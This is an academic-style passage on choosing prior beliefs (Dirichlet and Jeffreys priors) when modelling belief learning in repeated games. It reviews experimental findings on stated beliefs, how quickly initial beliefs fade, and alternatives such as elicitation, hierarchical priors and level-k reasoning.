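A Dirichlet prior also treats the order of past actions as irrelevant, even though the other players are learning. Nyarko and Schotter (2002), in *An Experimental Study of Belief Learning Using Elicited Beliefs*, tested how well simple counting describes people's beliefs. In their main experiment, 28 students played a two-action game 60 times against the same opponent. Before each round, they stated how likely the opponent was to choose each action and could earn up to 10 cents for an accurate forecast.

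The students' stated probabilities differed from the opponent's past frequencies by about 0.25 on average. They swung widely from round to round, while the frequencies soon settled. After 20 rounds, one more observation changes a prediction based on the Jeffreys prior by less than 0.05, and a stronger symmetric prior would allow even smaller changes. The students' choices were best responses to their stated beliefs about 75% of the time and to the frequencies about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices. The stated beliefs were therefore not just noise, and no choice of pseudo-count would reproduce them.

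Fischbacher and Gächter's students updated more steadily, but they did not count either. Their belief in each round was approximately

$$0.415 \times (\text{others' last contribution}) + 0.569 \times (\text{own last belief}) + 0.118$$

The weights were similar in the first and second halves of the experiment, whereas under a Dirichlet prior the weight on the latest round would fall as observations accumulated. In an undated version of their paper, Aoyagi and colleagues also report that the same history of play leads to different beliefs in games with a known end and games without one. If players had the same prior and only counted observations, the same history would lead to the same beliefs in both types of game.

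Modellers can give older observations less weight, as in weighted fictitious play, but this does not always help much. Possajennikov's best-fitting models discounted past observations by at most 3% per round. Counting past observations is also a reasonable way to forecast, even if people do something else. Nyarko and Schotter's students earned an average of $4.26 for their forecasts and would have earned $4.43 by reporting the past frequencies.

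### How long first beliefs last

A poor starting belief might not matter if players' observations soon outweigh it. After 100 observed donations, the six-category Jeffreys prior has a weight of only 3% in the next prediction. Nyarko and Schotter also estimated a separate Dirichlet prior for each student and found that this changed their results too little to report.

Game theorists have a more general version of this argument. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, summarise a theorem by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. If players assign positive probability to every event that really has positive probability, their predictions eventually come arbitrarily close to the truth. A Dirichlet prior can fail this condition. Suppose an opponent alternates between giving and not giving forever. The prior assigns positive probability to every finite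 stretch of this pattern but zero probability to the endless pattern. A player who only counts past moves will keep predicting that the opponent gives with probability of about one half, however long the game lasts.

A starting point that yields good predictions can still do harm, because a player's early actions affect what the others do. In one version of Possajennikov's game, a quarter of senders were of the first type. When everyone knew this, senders of that type chose the first message 20% of the time in rounds 21 to 36. When nobody knew it and most receivers started near 50%, they chose it 63% of the time. After the second message, receivers chose the first action 16% of the time when the proportion was known and 70% when it was not. When half or three quarters of senders were of the first type, knowing the proportion made no detectable difference to later play.

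Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy studied how priors affect long-run payoffs in *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs* (2019), first presented in 2015. Their computer player knew ten possible strategies for its opponent, one of which was correct, and updated its beliefs about them by Bayes's theorem. It played 78 different games with two actions per player, for 100 or 10,000 rounds depending on the opponent. The researchers compared ten ways of setting the prior, including a uniform one.

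The choice of prior could significantly change payoffs in the long run, even though the computer player eventually identified its opponent. Planning more rounds ahead could either increase or reduce this effect. Some possible opponents would switch permanently to a defensive strategy after a single deviation, so a wrong guess in an early round could lower the computer player's payoffs for the rest of the game.

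This result does not carry over directly to the choice between pseudo-counts of one half and one. The study used priors over whole strategies, and several strongly favoured some strategies over others. These priors were designed to raise payoffs or meet other goals, not to represent what a person would believe.

Evidence from people also suggests that early rounds can have lasting effects. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu, 2025) studied 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages, who played ten rounds in fixed groups of five. Contributions split early into a high path and a low path, which rarely converged. Groups were very likely to finish high if about 60% of members gave more than average in the first few rounds. When the others' contributions changed in one round, a person's own contribution changed by about the same amount in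 the next. These findings concern contributions, so they do not establish that different initial beliefs put the groups on different paths.

Fischbacher and Gächter's equations help explain how a first belief can fade for one person but persist in a group. If one student starts out more optimistic than everyone else and the others' contributions stay the same, only $0.569^9$, or 0.6%, of that extra optimism remains by the tenth round. If a whole population starts out more optimistic, its members give more, see each other giving more, and so have less reason to revise their beliefs. When the equations for beliefs and contributions are combined, about 89% of the difference survives each round, leaving about a third by the tenth.

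Data most reliably outweigh a player's first belief when the player observes many decisions that do not depend on what the player does. If a cautious first move prevents the player from learning, that belief may never change. Suppose people can find out whether others join the project only by joining it themselves. A player who starts at one half stays out, sees nothing and has no reason to change, whether the pseudo-count is one half or fifty. Only a player willing to join as an experiment would learn more.

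### The case for a benchmark

The prior with parameters of one half has a practical advantage over a more realistic one because the modeller does not fit it to the data. Pereda's data-based prior has six parameters, all estimated from the experiments that the model is supposed to explain. Version A has no such parameters, so it cannot match the first round simply by copying it. If a model with uninformed players reproduces later behaviour, the modeller has less reason to assume that people brought special knowledge to the game. If it fails, its errors may indicate what knowledge is missing.

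This is a good reason to include a benchmark, but not a reason to choose one half in particular, since the uniform and Perks priors also have no fitted parameters. Jeffreys's rule is at least a familiar convention, and a modeller who follows it cannot adjust the pseudo-count after seeing the results.

The benchmark does contain a hidden choice, because its strength depends on the number of options. The students in Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment could give any whole number of tokens from 0 to 20. With these 21 categories, the Jeffreys prior has a strength of 10.5, so the first three observed contributions would get a weight of $3/13.5 = 0.22$ in the expected contribution. If the rules had allowed only six amounts, the weight would have been 0.50. The students' estimated weight of 0.415 corresponds to a strength of about 4.2, though this comparison is approximate because they saw only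 the group's total contribution. But people seem unlikely to become less than half as responsive to others just because the rules offer 21 amounts instead of six.

### Other ways to set first beliefs

A modeller who wants more than a benchmark has several options.

| Approach | What the modeller needs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Asking players | Stated beliefs before the first round and after a few observations | The questions may change how people play |
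| Earlier games | Data from a game with similar rules and a similar description | Past choices do not reveal how firmly people hold their beliefs |
| Hierarchical prior | Repeated answers or choices from many players | Short experiments provide little information about each player |
| Level-k reasoning | Payoffs, and the share of players at each level | The predictions depend on what players want besides money |
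| Sensitivity analysis | A range of plausible priors | It does not identify the right one |

The most direct approach is to ask players, but this takes two questions. Their first answer gives the mean of the prior, and their second, after an observation, gives its strength. If a player's probability for an action rises from $p$ to $p'$ after they see it once, the strength is $(1-p')/(p'-p)$. Someone who moves from 0.5 to 0.6 has a prior strength of 4, whereas the Jeffreys prior for two actions has a strength of 1.

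People's answers to questions about their beliefs can be unreliable. Drouvelis and Marx (2021), in *Can Charitable Appeals Identify and Exploit Belief Heterogeneity?*, found that people's beliefs about others' donations were often logically inconsistent. Nyarko and Schotter found no sign that asking about beliefs changed behaviour, and Possajennikov found at most small effects. But Rutström and Wilcox (2008), in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, found that asking did change play in a game with unequal payoffs, though only for the players who faced a strong asymmetry. The priors they inferred from those players' choices were also stronger and more realistic when they had asked about beliefs. A modeller who measures beliefs by asking may therefore need a comparison group that isn't asked about them.

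Using data from earlier games avoids this problem and is most useful when the new players have had similar experiences. The modeller still has to choose the prior's strength separately, rather than let it default to one as it does in Pereda's data-based prior.

A hierarchical prior treats each player's pseudo-counts as draws from a distribution across the population, and the modeller estimates that distribution from everyone's data. It can represent varied beliefs without fitting each player separately. But it needs a lot of data on individuals, and Possajennikov had too few answers per person to estimate individual parameters.

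Level-k models describe how people reason about each other. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player best responds to random play, and a level-2 player best responds to level 1. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) applied this idea to whole strategies in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Using the strategies people chose and their beliefs about others' strategies, they classified a substantial fraction of people as level 1 or level 2.

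A level-1 player has the same average expectations as someone with the Jeffreys prior. But in the donation game, players at level 1 and above would give nothing if they cared only about money, so the model needs social preferences to explain first donations of about half the endowment. Wolff (2025) found that measured preferences explain much of people's behaviour on their own. Nash equilibrium, calculated from how much people said they would give in response to others, predicted average behaviour in one-shot public goods games fairly well.

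The modeller can test how sensitive the results are to the prior without new data, by rerunning the simulation with different priors. The analysis should separately vary the prior's mean, its strength and the differences between players. Comparing only the Jeffreys and uniform priors would not be enough, because they have the same mean and both are weak relative to 100 observed donations.
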